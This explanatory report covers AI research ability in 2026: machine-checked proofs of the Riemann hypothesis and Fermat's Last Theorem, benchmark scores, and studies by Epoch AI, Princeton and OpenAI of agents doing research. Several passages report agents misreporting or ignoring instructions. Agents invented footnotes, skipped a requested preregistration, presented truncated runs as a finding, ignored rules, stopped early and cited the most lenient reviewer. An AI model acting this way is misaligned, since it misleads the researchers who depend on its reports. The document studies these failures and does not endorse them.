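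Human review catches some of these errors but takes the hours described above. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread despite their imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. They think an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but is unacceptable when it acts alone. Retries don't help much when an agent acts alone, because an agent that has refunded the wrong customer can't recover the money by trying again.

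## Which kinds of research does AI already do at or above expert level?

AI has advanced furthest in research where a program can check the results, and in 2026 it solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. If a mathematician runs an agent ten times on a theorem, a program can check the proofs, so the mathematician may not have to read any of the failures. A company that does the same with its accounts still has to find the correct set of books.

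The checking program is usually Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A proof for human readers skips obvious steps, but a Lean proof must include every one, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains. Formalisation is the translation of a proof into this form. Most formal proofs build on Mathlib, a community library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

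### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function, now called the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. He conjectured that every zero other than the negative even integers has real part ½. This would mean that the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to mathematicians' estimates.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. He developed it with an internal version of Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions.

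Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy it. Alpöge started working in earnest on October 6. OpenAI announced a proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

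Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge described the method. Mathematicians had already proved the hypothesis for function fields, an analogue of the whole numbers built from polynomials. One proof, by Stepanov, constructs a function that vanishes many times over at each of the points being counted, which limits how many points there can be. The whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing many times over, because defining one would require something like differentiating a number.

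Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered the project towards a similar setting for the whole numbers. The proof imitates repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, which carry functions from one kind of symmetry to another. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a sum of length X. Alpöge said this choice would astonish his colleagues most.

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the decisive combination of methods came on November 15 and the generalised version a day later. The whole effort took about six weeks. Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he doesn't yet understand all of the mathematics.

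Credit for the Riemann proof should be shared between human and AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on unsolved problems uses the label "human + AI" for cases where AI was instrumental but didn't work autonomously, and the proof fits that description. Epoch introduced the label in September, after people had solved several problems by actively directing an AI in work that would probably have failed without it.

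The proof is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, too long for anyone to check by reading. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified it within a day. One independent program checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and another took just over three.

They had good reason to use several checkers. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown that a bug in Lean let it accept a bogus proof. A bogus proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass several separately written programs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument.

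### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, so Claude's task in August 2026 was to formalise a known argument. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led a community effort to formalise the proof since 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years.

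Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The researchers switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University, which organised the work as follows:

1. Every theorem statement is a node in a graph that records which theorems depend on which. Agents use the graph to decide what to prove next.
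2. Before an agent works on a statement, other agents usually check that it is true as written.
3. Statements and proofs are in separate files, which speeds up compilation.
4. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for results they can reuse.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of the agents' work. On the fourth day, one agent noticed that a lemma another had expected to take a few days depended on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur. The agents finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

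Dozens of agents proved the theorem in eleven days, proving 29,511 intermediate and final results along the way. Their code runs to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and otherwise offered only encouragement or remarks about priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". But the agents had a lot of help from earlier human work, since they followed a published version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from existing projects.

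The run used about six billion output tokens (the word fragments a model produces). At the $50 per million that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra, those would cost $300,000, not counting the text the agents read. This is only a rough guide because Anthropic used its own model, but a multi-year research grant might cover a sum of that size.

### Two results about the limits of computation

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about two formulas for combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 grid, each formula has more than six billion terms when written out (NDTV, *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*). A shortcut computes the determinant in fewer than a thousand multiplications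 and divisions. The new theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

OpenAI released nine more papers the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that one of them settles how quickly two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied, a question open since 1969. The usual method takes about n³ steps, and OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25. Any speedup on real computers will depend on how well programmers can implement the method.

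The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, from 2008, is that a quantum computer can't be exponentially faster than an ordinary one on random data, which almost never contain the hidden patterns that quantum computers exploit. In August, four Stanford researchers proved a special case, and in early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the full conjecture. Its system ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model and had the full proof on the third day, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). AI models also wrote the first draft of the paper and the Lean version. David Turturean built the system, revised the paper and takes responsibility for its correctness.

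### How often does AI solve a research problem?

Famous successes don't show how often AI succeeds. In a 2026 lecture cited in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Companies also often don't disclose how much computing power they used or how much a mathematician steered the model.

Benchmarks solve this problem by fixing the questions in advance, but their results depend heavily on which questions they include. FrontierMath consists of very hard problems with known answers that a program can check. On Tier 4, its hardest level, GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8%. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*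 (2026). The test is now too easy to separate the best models.

First Proof is closer to everyday research. Its problems arose in the work of mathematicians who had solved them but never published the solutions. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees reviewed the proofs without knowing who wrote them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade.

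The hardest test, from Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help, within 72 hours and $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none.

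The same model gets nearly everything right on FrontierMath but only 3% on the Erdős list. That 3% probably understates its mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and exhaust its budget while formalising it. The budget is also tiny compared with what companies spend on famous problems. By the estimate above, the Fermat run cost about a thousand times as much as one Erdős attempt.

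The score of 3% mostly reflects how hard the problems are. All of them were still open, and mathematicians had already given most of them a great deal of attention. A human expert given three days with one of them would almost certainly fail. On questions that someone has already stated precisely, the best systems now seem to be at or above the level of most professional mathematicians, although no one can yet count on them to solve any particular open problem.

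### Why mathematics suits AI

Proving a conjecture is a clear goal. An agent working on a proof doesn't need to guess what a client wants, and nobody will reject a correct proof because of its style.

Lean also checks proofs quickly and with near certainty, which makes many attempts worthwhile. If a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent try, its chance of at least one proof in 300 tries is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At $300 each, the tries would cost $90,000. Lean could find the correct proof among them in minutes or hours, while a referee who spent a week on each attempt could take nearly six years.

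Checking matters even more within a long proof. If each of the 29,511 theorems behind Fermat's Last Theorem had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about one in seven trillion. Lean keeps errors from accumulating by rejecting a faulty step before other agents build on it. Anthropic also reports that Claude uses partial Lean proofs to test its ideas while looking for new results.

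Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means, so an agent could prove a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture. For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers compared Alpöge's statement with the one already in Mathlib. For a less famous problem, a person who knows the field has to read the statement, but this is far less work than reading the proof.

### From computation to the laboratory

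Some other sciences partly share these advantages. In October, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed quantum circuits that improved on the best published ones with almost no human help, in some cases cutting the resources they need by a factor of ten or more. Infobae reports that one design cut the resources needed for the most demanding step of an optimisation algorithm by a factor of about 12, and that another came from a single 53-hour run. Circuits suit AI for much the same reason as proofs do, because a researcher can calculate the resources a circuit needs without building the machine.

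Terminal-Bench Science tests a broader range of computational work. Agents carry out scientific computing tasks by typing commands, and tests check what they produce. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 has scored 74.6%. The scores that OpenAI published for two of its own models show how uneven recent progress has been:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
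| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| MedChemBench (internal to OpenAI) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The score for scientific computing nearly tripled from one model to the next, while the three scores in biology and medicinal chemistry rose by five points or less. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks use different scales. OpenAI lists no human scores beside these results, so none of them, including the 64.6%, establishes that the model works at expert level.

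A benchmark score also cannot replace an experiment. If a model proposes that a drug slows the growth of a tumour, someone has to grow the cells, add the drug and wait. If each experiment takes two weeks and costs $5,000, the 300 attempts that cost $90,000 in the example above would instead cost $1.5 million, and one researcher running them one after another would need more than eleven years.

Experiments also give wrong results, so making many attempts is risky as well as expensive. Suppose 1% of an AI system's hypotheses are true, and experiments detect 80% of the true ones but appear to confirm 5% of the false ones. Of 300 hypotheses, three would be true. The experiments would appear to confirm two or three of these and about 15 false ones, so only about one in seven confirmed hypotheses would be true. In mathematics, 299 failed attempts do no harm because Lean rejects them.

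If 20% of the hypotheses were true instead, the same experiments would confirm 48 true ones and 12 false ones, so four in five confirmed hypotheses would be true. A laboratory therefore needs better guesses from AI, and merely producing more guesses can make matters worse. To show expert-level ability here, researchers would have to test AI and human proposals under the same conditions and compare how many survive a second experiment. An anecdote about one successful drug candidate has the same flaw as an announced proof, since readers don't know how many candidates failed.

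### Is a proof the goal?

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

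The Riemann proof, released ten weeks later, illustrates their point. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect the solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Nobody can learn that mathematics by reading 17 million lines of code. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was "super excited" by the news but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it yet. Buzzard was blunter about the Fermat project, saying in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics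 from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

Still, a proof is useful before anyone understands it. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books about what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Those results no longer depend on an assumption, so anyone who needs one for other work can use it now.

Understanding may also come later, as it often does with human proofs. Reviewers spent two months on Wiles's first version before one of them found a critical gap, which took him about a year to repair. Researchers began working on shorter versions of the Riemann proof within days, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively. According to Root.cz, several of the November results in computer science also share a framework based on the geometry of tensors. If people can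 learn that framework and use it on other problems, AI will have contributed ideas in addition to the results themselves.

The medallists' objection applies more strongly to the job of a mathematician than to the task of proving a theorem. A checked proof fully answers whether a conjecture is true, even if nobody can explain it. But a mathematics department also wants its members to explain why the conjecture is true, teach the idea to others and decide what is worth proving next. AI companies have so far published much less evidence about these parts of the job.

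## Which parts of research do people still do better?

A mathematician who gives an agent a conjecture has already done part of the research by deciding what to prove. Research involves choosing a question, designing and running a study to answer it, interpreting the results and writing them up. Epoch AI divides research similarly, from deciding priorities to communicating findings. OpenAI has adopted Epoch AI's classification to track its own agents, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

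Agents now run studies well and often suggest good questions. They are much weaker at deciding which ideas deserve more work and at noticing when a surprising result comes from a mistake in the set-up. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who gave AI systems work they had done themselves.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported how six models did on 11 tasks of the kind its staff do regularly. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new hire would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch's researchers marked the work by hand, using the criteria they would apply to an employee.

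In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score on Epoch's tasks, 65%. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. At 65%, a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met mostly the easier criteria.

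Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so the researchers had already dropped that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates the step in its daily work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on November 17, reported the next round of results. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. If the tasks and marking were the same as in October, the best model's gap to 100% roughly halved, from 35 points to about 18.

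Despite this gap, the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so models with equal benchmark scores can differ greatly in how well they do a research group's everyday work.

These reports followed from a smaller trial in February, in which Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate three tasks from his own job. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives the results and his forecasts of when AI would have a 50% chance of succeeding.

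| Task | Result in February 2026 | Even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model with over forty parameters | A working site, but many predictions were far from the original's | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey results, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

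Ho gave AI models a 10% or lower chance of completing each task by the end of 2026. The copying task takes him about two hours and requires almost no research judgement, so in February the models lacked much more than judgement. By October, the models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on open-ended work.

### Research questions with unpublished answers

Epoch's tasks are small compared with a whole research project. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a longer test. The core team, at Princeton University, included Rabanser and Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down the papers' main research questions. Agents then tried to answer them without seeing the papers, and the researchers reviewed the results.

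The team calls this a shadow evaluation. An agent can't have learned the answer in training and can't look it up online. The reviewers have spent months on the same question.

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to check the findings. Each agent had six days, a Linux machine, web access, credits for graphics processors and $3,000 to spend on AI models. The original authors rejected both agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, a strong reject. The team then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what went wrong.

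### Good ideas, dropped too soon

The Princeton agents had more trouble following through on ideas than coming up with them. Some of the directions they proposed impressed the expert reviewers, but the agents quickly gave up on these after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day, and neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after that.

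A negative result from a weak test is a bad reason to drop a promising idea. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and a quick trial on poor data would confirm it 40% of the time if it is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. After a negative trial, the idea still has a 22% chance of being right. A researcher who thought the idea important would look for better data, and the agents had plenty of time and money left to do so.

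Epoch's results are similar. Hong and colleagues found that models could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments worth running. In the November round, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

The most encouraging case comes from Ethan Mollick, who asked Claude Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved empirical problem in his own field, entrepreneurship, and write a paper about it. He reports in One Useful Thing that the model chose to study whether cheap registration creates real businesses or only more registered companies, which he considers an important topic. This is the only one of these cases in which the model both chose the question itself and wrote a full paper, since the Princeton team supplied its agents with questions.

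One success doesn't show how often a model would choose a promising research direction. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI believe they are still better than AI at picking these directions, though one of them was not at all sure this would last.

### Designing the study

To isolate the effect of the registration fee on how many companies people start, Mollick's model looked for natural experiments, which are events outside the researcher's control that abruptly change one factor. It found that Colorado had cut its fee for registering a limited liability company from $50 to $1, and that the United Kingdom had raised its fee from £12 to £50.

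The model estimated that registrations rose by about 17% in Colorado and fell by about 17% in the United Kingdom. Several later records of business activity showed no comparable change, which suggests that the additional companies did little business. The design is clever because the two fees moved in opposite directions, so a general boom in start-ups could not explain both the rise in Colorado and the fall in the United Kingdom.

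Mollick's first impression was that the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. The reviewers in the Princeton study thought much less of the designs they saw, and one, David Africa, called the experiments and choice of methods "bizarre". The models may explain part of this difference, because Fable 5.2 is newer than Opus 4.8. The field may also matter. Economists have used changes in fees and laws as natural experiments for decades, so a model can follow many published examples, whereas an open question in AI research may have no standard design.

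In some of METR's November tasks, an agent has to design an evaluation of AI that METR's staff would find useful, and in others it has to grade philosophical arguments. Success at both is a matter of expert judgement, and this is the part of METR's suite where models still do worse than people.

AI agents can fall short of people even when success is easy to measure. Epoch AI gave agents 3,000 GPU-hours (about two weeks on eight graphics processors) to rediscover a method for training AI models that people had already found but was new to the agents. The best result achieved about 35% of the human method's improvement. Even that may overstate how much of the idea the agent found, because ordinary tuning can improve a training run without any new idea.

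### Running it

Agents are strongest in the middle of a project, after someone has decided what to do. Even for the rejected papers, they read the literature, set up the graphics processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted manuscripts without a person's help. Mollick's model found public data and wrote the analysis code itself. It also read 1,186 stories from around the world to find out whether their plots have anything in common, a project Mollick thought went more smoothly than the paper.

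Managing the project was harder for the Princeton agents. They could see their spending, and their instructions encouraged them to use the whole $3,000 budget, but the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline. The agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore before settling on an approach and how often to have AI tools review their drafts. A person could have followed these instructions without special talent for research.

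The time agents save depends on how the work divides between the stages. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six of them spent running experiments. If agents run the experiments a hundred times faster, the project still takes a little over four weeks, so it is only about 2.5 times as fast. The Princeton team uses this principle, known as Amdahl's law, to argue that the slowest stage sets the overall pace.

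### Interpreting the results

GPT-6 Astra made the most instructive mistake in Epoch's October round while running a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a token budget, the limit on how much text a model can produce before the run stops, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

A mistake like this can distort a whole study. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly when the limit doesn't cut it off. If the limit cuts off 22% of its runs at random, its measured score falls to about 55%. If the limit mostly cuts off hard questions, which tend to need longer answers, the model will seem unable to handle hard questions. An experienced researcher who saw that many blank answers would probably check the settings first, then raise the limit and repeat the runs.

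Ho had noticed a related fault in February, in an article he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write about forecasts of AI progress. Forecasters had badly underestimated how well models would do on a cybersecurity test, and Claude explained that cybersecurity had received less public attention than coding or mathematics. The explanation was plausible, but Ho found no support for it in the article. In November, Epoch's researchers found that newer models still struggled to pick out the key findings from their results.

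A less obvious problem with Mollick's paper is that the model did not preregister the study as he had asked. Preregistering means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods before seeing the results. The model kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. Preregistration matters because a researcher who tries many analyses will eventually find an apparent effect by chance. If there is no real effect and each of 20 independent analyses has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

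The finding about fees could still be right, and the opposite movements in Colorado and Britain are evidence for it. But a reader who believed the study was preregistered would trust the finding too much.

### Nothing gets cut

The paper on registration fees is 182 pages long. Mollick had other agents criticise the drafts, and the model responded to every criticism by adding an analysis and never removed anything. He then used GPT-6 Pro as a peer reviewer, which twice found problems that the model had to fix. Each round of changes made the writing more convoluted. Mollick thinks the paper is close to a real contribution to the literature but unpublishable as it stands.

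A human author who receives ten criticisms usually answers some by running a new analysis and others by cutting a section that turns out to be a distraction. Deciding which to do requires a view of what the paper is mainly about, and the model seems to have lacked one.

The length also moves work from the author to the reader. Mollick spent less than an hour on the project, but a referee who took three minutes per page would need about nine hours to read the paper once, before checking any data. No human, including Mollick, has fully checked the results.

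The Princeton reviewers had the same complaint about different models. Viet Nguyen wrote that it was impossible to quickly separate "what is noise and what is important", and Africa found the prose "dense and heavily hedged". The agents had exceeded a strict length limit.

AI-made charts have a similar problem. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked it for a chart. The model included so much information that the chart didn't communicate effectively. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple one.

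### AI-written papers under review

The Princeton agents could find problems in their papers before any person read them, because they were instructed to have their drafts reviewed by another agent and several outside AI tools. R&D World reports that over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's own reviews never recommended acceptance. They were mostly "weak rejects", a milder verdict than the human experts gave.

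These reviews raised many of the issues that the experts later raised. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction. When the tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports.

AI systems therefore seem worse at acting on criticism than at finding faults. When an experiment can't support a paper's conclusion, the author has to run a different experiment or give up the conclusion. Adding a caveat doesn't fix the problem, though it may make the next AI review slightly more favorable.

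The researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they had committed to their early conclusions and could no longer use feedback. The cause affects how easily developers could fix the problem. If the agents had committed too early, a harness that periodically gave the project to a fresh agent might help a good deal, but fixing a lack of creativity would probably require a better model.

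### Small samples and interested graders

All this evidence comes from a few dozen pieces of work at most, and the graders' own jobs were often at issue. Both facts weaken the evidence, though to different degrees.

The October result, failure on all 11 tasks, is compatible with a model that can meet Epoch's standard on up to about a quarter of similar tasks. If the tasks are independent, a model that could meet the standard on 24% of such tasks would fail all 11 about 5% of the time, and one that could meet it on half would almost never do so. Epoch had also removed the chart task because AI could do it, so results on the remaining tasks understate how much of the group's work AI can take over.

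Two rejected papers are much weaker evidence. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, it will reject both of two typical human-written papers 56% of the time. The very low scores and the reviewers' reasons are more informative than the rejections.

The graders' interests could also have affected the results. Epoch's staff might mark harshly because they don't want AI to do their jobs, though they did hand over the chart task. The two Princeton reviewers, who are also co-authors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that the lead researchers are known for a particular position on self-improving AI. They recruited collaborators who didn't all share that position, and say they want to include "adversarial collaborators" in future.

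Possible grader bias is a stronger objection to the percentage scores than to the failures an outsider could confirm. Anyone with the files can count the runs that returned no answer, the invented footnotes, the unspent money and the pages over the limit. Whether a chart is cluttered or an experiment is bizarre depends more on the grader, and the percentage scores combine both kinds of fault.

Mollick's verdict is also hard to explain by self-interest. He called Fable 5.2 almost AGI, but still found the same inability to cut material that the Princeton reviewers complained about.

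Having AI models mark the work would not remove the bias, because in Epoch's November round the models preferred their own work to better work by people. The Princeton team decided against ordinary blind peer review because AI conferences often assign papers to reviewers with the wrong expertise, and many of the reviews are poor.

A better test would give the same question to agents and to human researchers, then have experts review all the papers without knowing who wrote them. The experts might still recognise the AI papers by their style, as GDPval's graders sometimes did. Each question would also take the human researchers months, and by then the agents would be several versions old. The Princeton study already has this problem, because its main agents ran on Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 is much better at freelance projects, but nobody has yet published a shadow evaluation of it.

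## How much of the research inside AI companies does AI do?

Tests of research judgement cover a few dozen pieces of work. AI companies have a much larger record because their researchers give work to agents all day. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, and its agents still fail to finish most of the longer tasks without help. Yet outside evaluators estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

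### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to the company's November report. By October, the share was 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

According to OpenAI's earlier report, from September, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and the company counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. A task's difficulty was the time a human would need, which was estimated without timing anyone. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, notes that the November report used an updated method, so some details may have changed.

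The rates could well be too high. Tasks with no clear outcome probably include much of the work that depends on judgement, where agents are weaker. AI judges can also be lenient, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions that assignments that seem finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

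Success also depends heavily on the type of work. The November report and a Russian summary of it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, give these rates:

| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
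| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Someone has to watch it for signs of trouble, which takes patience more than originality. Inference code has to work inside a large system that other people wrote, and an agent that misunderstands one part can break another.

### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI tracked whatever tasks its researchers chose to give to agents each month, rather than a fixed set as in a benchmark. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore reflect changes in the tasks as well as improvements in the models.

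As researchers learn which tasks agents do well, they may delegate more of those tasks, which would make a rising success rate overstate the agents' improvement. Suppose agents complete 75% of monitoring and technical help tasks but 30% of coding tasks. If monitoring and technical help grow from 10% to 35% of the work, the average success rate rises from about 35% to 46%, even though the agents haven't improved at any task. There is some evidence of such a shift. Research and infrastructure code dominated the agents' work in January, but by August OpenAI saw notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs, the two task types with the highest success rates.

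But researchers may also become more ambitious. According to the September report, they were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. Longer tasks don't distort the trend, because OpenAI compares tasks of similar length, but harder tasks of the same length lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. The true improvement could therefore be larger or smaller than the published one. OpenAI could find out by giving each new model the same sample of requests saved from March.

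Researchers still delegate very little high-level planning to AI agents. It made up a minimal fraction of the text agents produced, even after eight months of growth in every category.

### Who had the ideas?

For the November report, OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. One was GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers responsible for its pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea, though models helped to implement those ideas.

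Some pretraining researchers gave different answers for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, saying they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining, credited people with all the ideas they named.

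These are recollections from a small number of people, who may find it hard to say where an idea began. In the second pretraining case, for example, the idea failed until someone modified it, so it arguably had two authors.

Researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas and results are worth pursuing. They also complained about "AI slop", low-quality work that needs close review before anyone builds on it at scale. According to the Russian summary, the researchers think they are better than AI at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

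Even so, researchers value the agents highly. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

Naam uses the company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person up to about 16 minutes. The time horizon estimated from benchmark scores is roughly nine hours, 33 times as long. In a similar chart that Google DeepMind published for its own staff, the limit is about nine minutes, while the benchmark estimate is roughly six hours, 41 times as long.

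The nine and six hours are estimates, not direct measurements, based on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities and a rule of thumb that five more points on the index double the 80% horizon. The METR result that Naam cites, four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is 15 times OpenAI's figure, though newer models would presumably do better.

Naam's 16 minutes is plausible. Suppose a typical task in each group takes 2.8 or 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. METR's logistic curve then gives these horizons:

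| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This check is rough because such a curve always fits two points exactly, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks used here. Naam's figure also includes an upward adjustment, so the close match is partly luck.

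He says that growth between June and October was dramatically slower than forecasters expected. The rough calculation supports this at 80% success, where the horizon rose by only about 30% in seven months. But the 50% horizon still grew substantially over the same period. It more than doubled, at a rate of one doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's tests.

The 80% horizon may grow so slowly partly because some failures have nothing to do with a task's length. A researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool may break. If one request in ten is bound to fail for such reasons, the agents succeeded on 51% and 39% of the other requests in October, and the 80% horizon becomes 26 minutes instead of 16. If one in five is bound to fail, even a perfect agent can't get above 80%. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for these problems and found that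 his conclusions barely changed. He is right that such an adjustment closes little of a 33-fold gap.

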